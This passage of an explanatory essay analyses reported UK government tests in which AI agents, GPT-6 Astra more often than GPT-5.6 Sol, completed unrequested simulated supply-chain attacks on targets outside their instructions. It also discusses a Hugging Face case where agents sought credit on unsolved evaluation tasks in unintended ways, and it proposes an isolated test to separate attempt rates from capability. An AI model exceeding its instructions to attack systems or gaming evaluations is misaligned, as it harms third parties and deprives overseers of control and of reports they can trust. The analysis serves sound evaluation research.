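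AISI has measured one such rate for simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software or services the victims rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

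If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. With those counts, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 8 to 38 percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. But the rates can't be used to predict incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the simulation was built to contain an opportunity for such an attack, and nobody knows how often ordinary tests or jobs include one.

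### Capability and conduct

Astra did better than Sol on Irregular's long attack scenarios, so an official who expected the higher-scoring model to complete more unrequested attacks would have been right. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, though, and there are two ways to explain the difference:

$$P(\text{completes unrequested attack}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{completes} \mid \text{tries})$$

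If both models tried an attack in 30% of runs, Astra would have to complete 97% of its attempts and Sol 21%, and the whole gap would come from ability. If both instead completed every attack they tried, Astra would have to exceed its instructions over four times as often as Sol. A capability score can help estimate how often a model's attempts succeed, but not how often it makes them. *ScopeBench* found that models with similar capability followed their instructions to different degrees, which suggests that the rate of attempts varies for reasons other than capability.

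The remedies also differ. If both models are equally likely to attempt unrequested attacks, every improvement in ability will make completed attacks more common until developers reduce that tendency. If Astra is more likely than Sol to attempt them, something about its training or instructions probably changed, and its developer could look for the cause. To distinguish the two cases, AISI would have to report abandoned and failed attempts as well as completed ones.

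The Hugging Face case suggests that which tasks an agent fails may be more informative than its average score. SC Media UK quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents had left 22% of the evaluation tasks unsolved, but that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since an agent has little reason to discuss a task it has finished. But OpenAI also believes that the difficulty of these tasks, combined with the agents' persistence, contributed to the agents' attempts to get credit in unintended ways.

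An evaluator could test this by giving several models two tasks, one they can solve and one that is impossible within the rules, with the same opportunity to go beyond their instructions in each. The test would have to run on an isolated network, and the evaluator would count every attempt to go beyond the instructions, successful or not. If these attempts occurred mainly during the impossible task, a high average score would be little reassurance, because a client's network may well contain nothing for the agent to find.
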